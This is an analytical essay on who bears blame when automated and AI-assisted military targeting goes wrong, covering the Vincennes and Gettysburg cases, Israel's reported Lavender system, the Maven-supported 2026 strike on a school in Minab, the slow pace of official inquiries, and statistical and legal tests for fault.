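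### Does blame fall on the nearest operator?

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like these. She argues that automation spreads control over many people and machines, while the public and the courts still look for one person who was in control. They choose the operator because the operator was the last to touch the system, and blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

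Elish's main examples come from civilian life. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. An indicator light had misled them because it showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, while the valve was stuck open. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the aircraft to pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height. They made serious errors and everyone on board died. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that accounts of such accidents concentrate on those mistakes and neglect the decisions that set the operators up to fail.

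The *Vincennes* inquiry only partly fits Elish's argument. It cleared the technology: Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", and the inquiry attributed the disaster to the effects of stress on the crew. But Fogarty and Crowe refused to hold the crew culpable, and most of the blame went to Iran. The Patriot inquiries count more clearly against Elish, because they criticised the rules after finding that the crew had followed them.

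The *Gettysburg* case comes closest to her description, since the captain received most of the blame while the public summary left out the equipment. But he had a good deal of control, unlike an operator put at a console with a single button. He commanded the ship, had authority over how his crew tracked friendly aircraft, and could have found out that the identification system was failing. The investigators may still have been too hard on him, given how little time the Navy had allowed for training together. Wikoff's admission also conflicts with the prediction that an organisation will protect those higher up.

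Three cases cannot refute a tendency, especially as the armed forces were investigating themselves in most of them. A navy embarrasses itself when it blames a captain it trained and promoted, so it has a reason to hold back that a manufacturer blaming a customer does not. The severity of the harm also did not predict the severity of the judgement. Nobody on the *Vincennes* was left with even a letter of censure after 290 deaths, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s captain was harshly criticised for an error that killed no one. The nationality of the victims could be part of the reason, as could a change in the Navy's standards over 36 years or the later captain's weaker grounds for his decision.

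Elish's argument may be more useful as advice to investigators than as a prediction. In all three cases the officials who had shaped the operators' choices beforehand got off lightly. The inquiries usually described these officials' failures, as a lack of training or a poor procedure, but apart from Wikoff they rarely linked them to a named person.

### Plans for defence at machine speed

New defences will leave people even less time to decide. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome, which is meant to include interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for roughly three minutes. If, for illustration, sensors need 40 seconds to confirm the launch and its direction, and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach the missile, 20 seconds remain for a decision.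 No president could take a call, hear the evidence and decide in that time, so political leaders would have to authorise such shots in advance.

Counter-drone operators can run out of time because of the number of drones rather than their speed. In August 2025 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to speed up its work against small drones, most of which are slow. If a radar detects a drone 3 km away, flying towards a base at 50 metres per second, the base has a minute of warning. If 50 drones come at once, an operator has about a second for each. She might reasonably approve firing on the whole group, but she could not check whether one of them was a hobbyist's drone or a light aircraft.

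The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts supervised defences of bases and ships from review by senior officials, so a base's drone defences could skip that review. Golden Dome's network of interceptors in orbit probably could not, because protecting a whole country does not look like local defence of a base or ship. In either case, a commander would still have to decide when to turn on the automatic mode. For Golden Dome, the president or the defence secretary would also have to decide which commander may do this, and under what conditions.

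That delegation ought to be in writing and name the person who made it, since it may be the last decision that a person makes before a shot. It should also cover mistakes, such as shooting down a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts, which resembles a missile during its first minutes of flight. Destroying one could start a war. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers have not settled whether a state may plead self-defence when it honestly but wrongly believed that it was under attack. A government that has automated its response would find this plea even harder to make, because no official would have formed a belief about that particular rocket.

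The *Gettysburg* case suggests that permission for automatic fire should also lapse when the equipment it depends on fails. A commander who allows automatic fire at anything that does not identify itself as friendly is assuming that friendly aircraft can identify themselves. If technicians know that the identification system is broken, they need the authority to switch off the automatic mode, or at least a direct line to someone with that authority.

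Developers of drone defences also increasingly use learning systems to tell drones from birds and aircraft by their shape, sound or movement. Fogarty could work out how the false F-14 had probably arisen because he knew how the ship's equipment processed a signal. An investigator with a learned classifier might recover the input and the score but not why the system gave that score. The commander who authorises the automatic mode can still protect herself and others by asking in advance how often the system will make mistakes at her base. At a base beside an airport with 1,000 flights a day, even an error rate of one in 20,000 means that the system will mistake a civilian aircraft for a target about once every 20 days.

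## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* had to decide quickly because they thought something was flying at them. People who pick targets for an air campaign rarely face such a deadline, since most of the buildings on their lists will still be there the next day. In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American forces used software that can produce targets much faster than human staff, and insiders from both wars say their colleagues checked its output too little. Almost all of these insiders are anonymous, and neither military has published the records that could confirm or refute their accounts.

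### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it scored other people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

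About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. Staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by the system and judged that it had correctly marked 90% of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

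If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The sample size is a minor problem, since the usual 95% margin of error for 300 people is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the figure applies to only one cut-off score. The officers said the number of marked people depended on where the army set the cut-off. Lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the share of mistakes probably rises. The definition of a correct answer is also doubtful. One source complained that the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A checker who used the same loose definition would count marking such a worker as correct, although he might be a civilian protected from attack.

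The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' account is compatible with such directives, since analysts can carry out a required examination in 20 seconds. However, it contradicts the military's denial that the software makes predictions, and outsiders cannot determine which is correct without seeing the software or its logs.

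At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, or two ordinary working weeks for 77 people. Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists, so it could probably have found that many people, though not all of its analysts would have had the right training. A militant may stay at a known address for only an hour, but an analyst can check who he is before anyone locates him. If the officers are right, most of the haste in checking identities was therefore induced.

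An officer had little chance of catching a mistake in 20 seconds. The commanders who adopted the lists were much better able to foresee mistakes. They had an error rate from their own sample, so they could expect thousands of mistakes without understanding how the scores arose. The same sources said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one low-ranking militant. If so, people set that limit, and the use of a classifier neither explains nor excuses it. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually.

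### Maven and the language models that feed it

The Maven Smart System, which American forces used in Iran, handles more of the targeting process. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, doing in minutes what used to take hours or days. The program can suggest targets and help staff decide how to strike them, including what fuel and munitions they will need.

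Language models play a supporting role. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents, and Maven takes in the results. A summary can mislead in ways its reader cannot detect, for example by leaving out the date of an old report. Albergotti's sources did not trace any error in Iran to such a summary.

They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed site such as a naval base would normally be a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance from a list. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, has built up this list over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, pixel by pixel.

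### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers heard bombs were falling on Tehran and telephoned parents to collect their children. One father took his ten-year-old son home early. He offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

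The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the building's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. In those years a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

Accounts differ about how many missiles hit the school and how quickly. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound, while a UN mission later counted two on the school itself. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who said the second missile arrived less than a minute after the first. It also quotes a doctor who said staff had time to move pupils to a prayer room and call their parents before the second one hit. If the gap was less than a minute, probably nobody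 could have checked the result of the first missile before the second landed, and the decision that mattered was to launch both. If it was several minutes, an inquiry would have to ask who was watching, since newer Tomahawk missiles can receive new instructions in flight.

Reported death tolls also vary, partly because many bodies were so badly damaged that families and doctors needed DNA tests to identify them. The UN mission's figures below come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and one version of the Iranian state media's figures comes from Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

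| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |
| The UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |

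The figure of 168 children probably comes from mistaking the early total death toll for the number of children killed. Iran kept using 168 in its publicity after its prosecutor had lowered the toll, and its football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with that number. The name-based counts from Airwars and the prosecutor agree closely and seem the most reliable.

### Why the school was still on the list

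The first explanation appeared within two weeks. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) carries a New York Times report on the military's preliminary findings. According to these findings, CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labeled the school as part of the base.

A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the target as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not reach enough of the staffs and agencies involved. The people who prepared the target apparently never learned of it. This can easily happen when an analyst records a finding in a tool that does not feed the targeting database.

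Cohen reports that senior officers bypassed warnings in important databases that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said that the officers did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. These sources did not say that any of the warnings mentioned a school.

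Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but none assessed the site before the strike, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating the no-strike lists, which record places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that this work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. He also said that the no-strike list was out of date while he worked at the Pentagon, and that people there knew it, so the cuts seem to have worsened an existing problem.

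A person with an internet connection could also have found the school. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how visible it was, and Albergotti writes that Iranian business listings included it. Any of these checks would have been enough if someone had been assigned to make them and had looked at something other than the DIA's record.

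### How accounts of the software's part changed

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would have been less likely to make this error because it can take in much more material. Albergotti also wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. That claim became harder to accept in July, when Cohen reported the warnings about old data.

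Just Security was more cautious before the later reports appeared. It noted that officials thought an AI error unlikely, but raised the possibility that Maven had passed on the DIA's label without checking it. In that case the software would have repeated an existing mistake, but might have made the label look like fresh analysis.

In September, Bloomberg published an account much closer to this second possibility. As EconoTimes summarises it, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The system had also cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired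 general and former CENTCOM commander, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, old images and an over-reliance on AI. Outsiders cannot check the inquiry's wording until the Pentagon publishes it.

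The accounts from March and September conflict less than their headlines suggest. Humans were to blame, since people supplied the wrong label and people approved the strike. But others may have questioned the label less because the software presented it as a recommendation. The March sources were wrong, or at least premature, only if they meant that the software had no influence on how carefully anyone checked.

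"Over-reliance" could describe two different failures. Staff may have believed that Maven had compared the record with recent images when it had not, which would point to bad training or a misleading display. Or they may have known it had not and trusted it anyway, which is much closer to recklessness. The published accounts do not specify which happened.

CENTCOM has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is reasonable if the software compares each record with new images, because the check then does not depend on the old label. However, it could also give staff another reason to stop checking targets themselves. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

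### How many reviewers a tempo needs

By one reported figure, the campaign in Iran involved 5,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people can work at once and can start before the war does. It would be more useful to know how many reviewers this pace requires.

If targets arrive at a rate *r* and each takes a reviewer a time *t* to check, the number of reviewers needed at any moment is *N* = *r* × *t*. For example, if 1,000 targets arrive each hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour, *N* is 1,000 × 1/6, or about 167. With three eight-hour shifts a day, the force needs about 500 reviewers.

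| Tempo | 20 seconds per target | Ten minutes per target | One hour per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 targets in 96 hours (52 an hour) | 1 reviewer | 9 | 52 |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 6 | 167 | 1,000 |

Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven, wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. She also reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a target that is obviously a school bus, but hardly enough to find out whether a building's use has changed in the past ten years.

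The review workload for Iran looks more manageable. Checking all 5,000 targets in the last 48 hours before the war, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 833 hours of work, or about 17 people on duty at a time. Spending an hour on each target would have taken about 104 people on duty at a time, or a little over 300 in three shifts. Maven alone had about 50,000 users in January, so the Pentagon did not obviously lack the staff. It might answer that few of them were trained to judge targets, and that a force planning a surprise attack cannot show its target list to hundreds of people. The need for secrecy is real, but the United States chose when to start the war and could have begun checking weeks earlier.

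More reviewers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same record. Suppose one reviewer misses a mistaken target 20% of the time. If a second reviewer uses separate evidence and errs independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both rely on the DIA's label, the second repeats the first one's mistake, and both still miss it 20% of the time. A large staff that approves targets from a single database may therefore be less useful than one person who checks a recent photograph.

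### Old failings or a chosen tempo

On one reading, Minab was an old kind of accident, and AI only passed on an existing error. The database had mislabeled the school for about a decade, and the analyst's discovery had been lost years before the war. The naval base in Minab was a lawful target, and planners would probably have listed it for the first day with or without Maven. A person entering coordinates from the same database would have hit the same school. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without AI, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

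On the other reading, the targeting process moved too fast for anyone to catch the mistake, although no incoming missile required that speed. Every large database contains old records, which is why a targeting process includes people whose job is to check them. According to Cohen's sources, commanders set aside warnings about the age of the data because they wanted targets quickly. Bloomberg's sources describe a list that took minutes to prepare, staff who trusted it too much, and specialists who never assessed the site.

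The first reading explains how the mistake arose and the second explains why nobody corrected it before the strike, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The second seems more important for responsibility. Whoever failed to update a record in 2016 may have been careless, but could hardly have foreseen this attack. A commander who sets aside a warning about old data while approving strikes knows of the risk and can wait a day or drop the uncertain targets. If Cohen's sources are right, that commander meets the control condition and much of the knowledge condition, even though he did not know that the building was a school.

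The second reading still assumes that people with more time would have used it to check, which they do not always do. The DIA had about ten years to correct the label, and software had not sped up the target list that led to the Belgrade bombing. Records from other strikes could test the assumption. If reviewers with an hour per target removed 5% of the sites from their lists, and reviewers with a few minutes removed 0.5% from similar lists, the shorter time would clearly have weakened the review. If both groups removed about the same share, the haste would matter less than the quality of the database.

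The opacity of the model itself seems to have played little part, because seeing that a record is ten years old doesn't require understanding the model's weights. But Maven may have been opaque in practice to the officers who used it, if the screen showed a recommendation without the date of the record or the warning attached to it. Some of the fault would then belong to the people who decided what Maven should display. If the date and the warning were on the screen and officers clicked past them, that fault would belong to the officers and to whoever was hurrying them. A log of what appeared on the screen would show which happened.

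### Whether the strike was a war crime

In an analysis published before the UN mission reported, Just Security found it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, since the site was fixed and anyone could see the school in commercial satellite images. But it doubted that the strike was a war crime under the Rome Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It considered dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code the most likely charge against individuals. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed through negligence or by choice to perform it, but would not have to prove that the officer meant to hit civilians.

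Dereliction fits the facts well, but Article 92 applies only to people in uniform. Prosecutors could use it to charge an officer who approved the target without checking the data, but not Hegseth, a civilian, over the cuts to the civilian-harm office, or the civilians who designed Maven. The narrower charge might therefore shift blame down to the people who had the least influence over the tempo.

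On September 17, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that, in the mission's view, the missiles were aimed at the school building and did not hit it by going astray or as collateral damage from the strike on the base. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The mission concluded that American forces were aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

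The intelligence about a commander complicates the explanation based on the old label. If planners believed that a particular man was in the building that morning, they could argue that the time pressure was partly inherent because he might leave. But his supposed presence would not have shown what the building was, and they could have found that out long before he was due to arrive. Believing he was there would also have given them a reason to examine the building closely.

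The mission and Just Security disagree mainly about the mental element. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Recklessness would not be enough under the stricter reading of the Rome Statute. Just Security also thought command responsibility was unlikely to apply unless commanders had specific warning of the misclassification. Cohen later reported that commanders had ignored warnings, which partly meets this condition, but the warnings were about old data in general.

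The mission's finding is also about a state, whereas a prosecutor would have to identify a person who was aware of the risk. The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. According to YAC News, the mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions and official Iranian statements. Such evidence is good for establishing what hit the school and how recognizable it was as a school, but only American records and witnesses can show what a particular officer at CENTCOM knew. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so a trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely in any case.

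### An inquiry without a published report

The military knew within a week that it had probably hit the school. By then, Cohen reports, it had completed the first two of three stages in assessing the strike's effects, and the results pointed to American responsibility. By March 12 it had opened a formal investigation, which officials expected to take months and to include interviews with everyone from the planners to the strike crews, according to Michigan Public (2026). President Trump had meanwhile blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks.

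A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the investigation "complex" in May and promised to publish the findings when it was finished. In June Trump said nobody had hit the school on purpose, but around the start of July he told reporters he did not think the United States had hit it. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

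By early July the military had still not ordered the third stage of its assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They suspected that leaders feared another embarrassing result, because a DIA assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because the agencies that normally do it might have been at fault, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years. The official's point about independence is sound, since the DIA's own label was wrong, but it does not explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews while others were still choosing targets in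 Iran and could have learned from them.

Members of both parties in Congress asked for more information. On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide a publication date by October 26. On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also describes this plan. As of early December, there is no sign that the Pentagon has published the report.

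Until it does, the public account of what happened inside CENTCOM rests largely on anonymous sources whose motives readers do not know. An intelligence officer has reason to blame commanders for ignoring warnings, a commander to blame the DIA's data, and someone close to Maven to blame human error. Several news organisations reported overlapping stories, which is some evidence that the stories are true, but the same few officials may have talked to more than one organisation. The conclusion that American missiles destroyed a working school does not depend on these sources, because missile fragments, videos and satellite images independently support it.

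The anonymous accounts do not prove most of the facts that would decide individual blame. They do not name the person who approved the target or establish how long that person spent on it. They do not show whether Maven's recommendation changed anyone's mind about a base that was already on a list, whether a language model had summarised any of the documents, or whether the warnings about old data reached the officer who gave the final approval. The officers' accounts of Lavender have a similar gap, since an outsider cannot link any particular death in Gaza to a score, a cut-off or a 20-second check.

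## Why blame may be settled only long after the event

Armed forces were slow to explain mistaken strikes even before they had learning systems, so the complexity of AI may not be the reason for the Pentagon's long silence about Minab. Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how slow they could be. As far as anyone knows, no learning system helped to choose either target.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew picked the nearest large building that matched a verbal description of the target. They had taken off in a hurry, without the list of protected sites.

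The official account changed several times in the first few days. On October 6 the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, told the Senate that US forces had hit the hospital by mistake, and President Obama apologised the next day. Campbell summarised the investigation's findings in November. The following April the military published a redacted report and announced administrative measures, such as reprimands, against 16 people. Nobody faced criminal charges, because the investigators found that the crew had not known it was firing on a hospital.

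On August 29, 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and taken him for a bomber. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* contrasts the Pentagon's assurances in the following days with the evidence that the strike killed no militants. The military admitted its mistake on September 17, a week after the New York Times published its own investigation. In November the Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, but found no violation of the law. In December the Pentagon decided to punish no one. It kept the investigation report classified, as Just Security notes, and the New York Times obtained redacted pages only in January 2023,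 after suing.

| Event | First official admission | Findings published | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, July 1988 | Same day | Redacted report after 47 days | None |
| Patriot and the British Tornado, March 2003 | Within about a day | British summary after about 14 months | None announced |
| Kunduz, October 2015 | 3 days | Summary after 53 days, redacted report after 209 | Administrative measures against 16 people, announced after 209 days |
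| Kabul, August 2021 | 19 days | Summary after 66 days, redacted pages after about 16 months | None, decided after 106 days |
| *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | Same day | About 11 months | Captain relieved after about a month, reason not stated; other measures secret |
| Minab, February 2026 | No formal admission after 280 days | None after 280 days | None known |

Six famous cases are a poor sample, since most strikes never lead to a public inquiry. Still, the navies and air forces in the older cases took between seven weeks and 14 months to publish anything substantial, even though they had no learning system to explain. Publication has been slow for Minab compared with Kunduz and Kabul, the most similar cases, but not compared with the Tornado case.

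### How much of the delay comes from opacity

The opacity of the software seems to explain very little of the delay at Minab. Lawmakers say the investigating general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to KEYT. That was at most 61 days after the strike. Even if opacity had accounted for all of that time, it would explain no more than 61 of the 280 days, or 22%. Crust News, relaying Bloomberg, wrote in October that the report had been nearly finished for months. The April version may have had gaps that took time to fill, but no published account says that investigators were waiting for someone to explain a model's output.

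Secrecy, politics and procedure also cause delay, and are easier to identify. In June, Reader Supported News carried a report that the Pentagon might classify the findings and never release them. Officials also planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections. Any inquiry takes time because investigators have to interview people who are still deployed, suspects may consult lawyers, commanders review the draft, and officials then black out the secrets.

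Investigations of civilian harm are also short of staff. The Intercept (2026) reports that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one. It quotes an official as saying that this person still had not finished the cases from Yemen, and a second official expected the backlog to last several years. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. According to ScheerPost (2026), an opinion site, the Pentagon's inspector general found that month that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm programme.

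Opacity may make an inquiry's findings less certain without delaying them. An investigator who cannot explain why the software scored a building so highly will probably finish on schedule rather than wait five years for better methods. She will write that staff relied too much on AI and leave the score unexplained.

### Who fired, and what the decision rested on

An inquiry into the bakery strike would have to establish who fired, what the decision was based on, whether the system was defective, and who should have known. Some of these questions can be answered years after others.

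After a missile strike, who fired is usually settled first. According to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), officials in the American inquiry said they knew within hours that their own forces had hit the school in Minab. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an interest in the matter, but the claim is plausible because a force knows where it sent its missiles. On March 5, Reuters reported that a first internal inquiry pointed to US forces, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By March 11, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) was describing a "targeting error".

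More than three years passed between the NotPetya cyberattack and the American charges against Russian officers. Sixteen years after the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, Malik and colleagues find no public record of which unit or commander authorised it.

A force that has kept the inputs and the model version can establish in weeks what a decision was based on. Without those records, outsiders have to guess. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, working inside Maven, had identified the school as a target. Yet the military's preliminary findings, reported in the press in March, had already traced the error to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Claude may also not have been the only language model involved. In a sworn statement in June, the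 Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of xAI's Grok had also contributed to Maven's work during the war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). An inquiry would have to establish which supplier's model, if any, had been used on a particular target.

### Whether the system was defective

One wrong output is weak evidence that a system is worse than its maker promised. Suppose the maker promised an error rate of 10%, and an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 20% instead. She then learns that one output, chosen at random, was wrong. An error is twice as likely if the true rate is 20%, so the odds of the higher rate double from 1:9 to 2:9. Her estimate of the chance that the system is worse than promised rises from 10% to 18%, which is hardly enough to justify accusing anyone.

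To do better she needs verified cases, meaning outputs for which somebody has independently established the truth. If the promised error rate is *p*₀ and the true one is *p*₁, the usual approximation for the number of cases is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The factor 1.645 limits the risk of condemning a system that keeps its promise to 5%. The factor 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one that does not. For 10% and 20%, the formula gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69 cases. A system as good as promised would make about seven errors in 69 cases and the bad one about 14, and the investigator would call the system defective if she counted 12 or more. (Because errors come in whole numbers, this rule really catches the bad system about 75% of the time, so she would want a few more cases.)

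Rarer errors need far more evidence. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that one investigator can verify one case a week.

| Promised error rate | True error rate | Verified cases needed | Time at one case a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 69 | 16 months |
| 3% | 6% | About 260 | 5 years |
| 1% | 2% | About 790 | 15 years |

Ten investigators would need seven weeks for the first row and 18 months for the last, so staffing greatly affects how long the work takes. Comparing the system with people requires even more evidence. One of the Senate bills that Just Security describes would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. If the humans err 10% of the time and the machine 20%, the same kind of test needs about 157 verified decisions from each.

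In a war, strikes happen faster than anyone can verify what they hit. A force may hit 40 buildings a day, but somebody then has to find out what was in them. The buildings are often in territory the force does not control, and the strikes have destroyed much of the evidence. Aerial images can show whether a roof collapsed, but rarely whether the man underneath it belonged to an armed group. Nobody learns the truth about most of the targets that officers rejected.

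The formula works only for a random sample, and the cases that get verified are not one. Families, journalists and aid groups report strikes that killed civilians, so a file of complaints will make almost any system look terrible. If a force counts every strike without a complaint as correct, the same system will look excellent. The formula also assumes that every case comes from the same version of the software, so an update every two months would restart the count long before a lone investigator reached 69 cases.

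An investigator with the old version of the software could find a specific flaw more quickly by showing it pictures of 50 bakeries. If it labels 45 of them as rocket workshops, she has found a serious fault in an afternoon, even if its error rate over all buildings is still the promised 3%. The maker could then truthfully say that the product met its specification, even though the baker's family is right that a defect killed him. A court's decision between them may depend on whether the contract promised an average error rate or a certain accuracy on particular kinds of building.

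### Who should have known

Blame is usually settled last, because it depends partly on whether the system was defective and who knew about the defect.

Investigators don't always have to wait for the technical answer. According to a letter to the defence secretary from Senator Kaine's office (2026), the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" even after an analyst had warned about the building. If that is right, several people had the chance to correct the record, whatever the software did later. The UN's fact-finding mission judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News.

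Hindsight can distort late judgments. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. About a quarter of those who had to decide before any flood thought it should. More than half of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying for a watcher, although both groups had the same information about the risk.

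Learning systems could make hindsight bias worse. In 2031, investigators examining the bakery strike will know that classifiers confuse ovens with workshops, and they may have software that recognises the bakery at once. This could make the major look careless for missing something that few people knew at the time of the strike. Under the law, judges must consider only what she could have known then, but people cannot simply forget an outcome when instructed to.

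A review panel that does not know the outcome could reduce the problem. Staff could give experienced officers 20 target files in their original form, including the bakery's, and eight minutes for each. If 18 out of 20 officers approve the bakery as a target, it would be hard to call the major's approval reckless, though the result might still count against the headquarters that set the eight-minute limit. Such a review works only if the files survive and the officers do not recognise a famous case, which is a reason to hold it early.

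Judgments made in hindsight can be lenient. Witnesses forget over time and adjust their stories to match each other's. By 2031, a hasty approval may also look normal.

### What delay costs

Waiting for blame to be settled is itself a harm to bereaved families. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an "accountability vacuum" after Minab that left the families without resolution. Four months after the strike, they still had no complete list of the dead, and the article blamed both Iran's use of the attack for propaganda and the Pentagon's silence. Volunteers and researchers have since filled part of that gap by identifying the victims by name.

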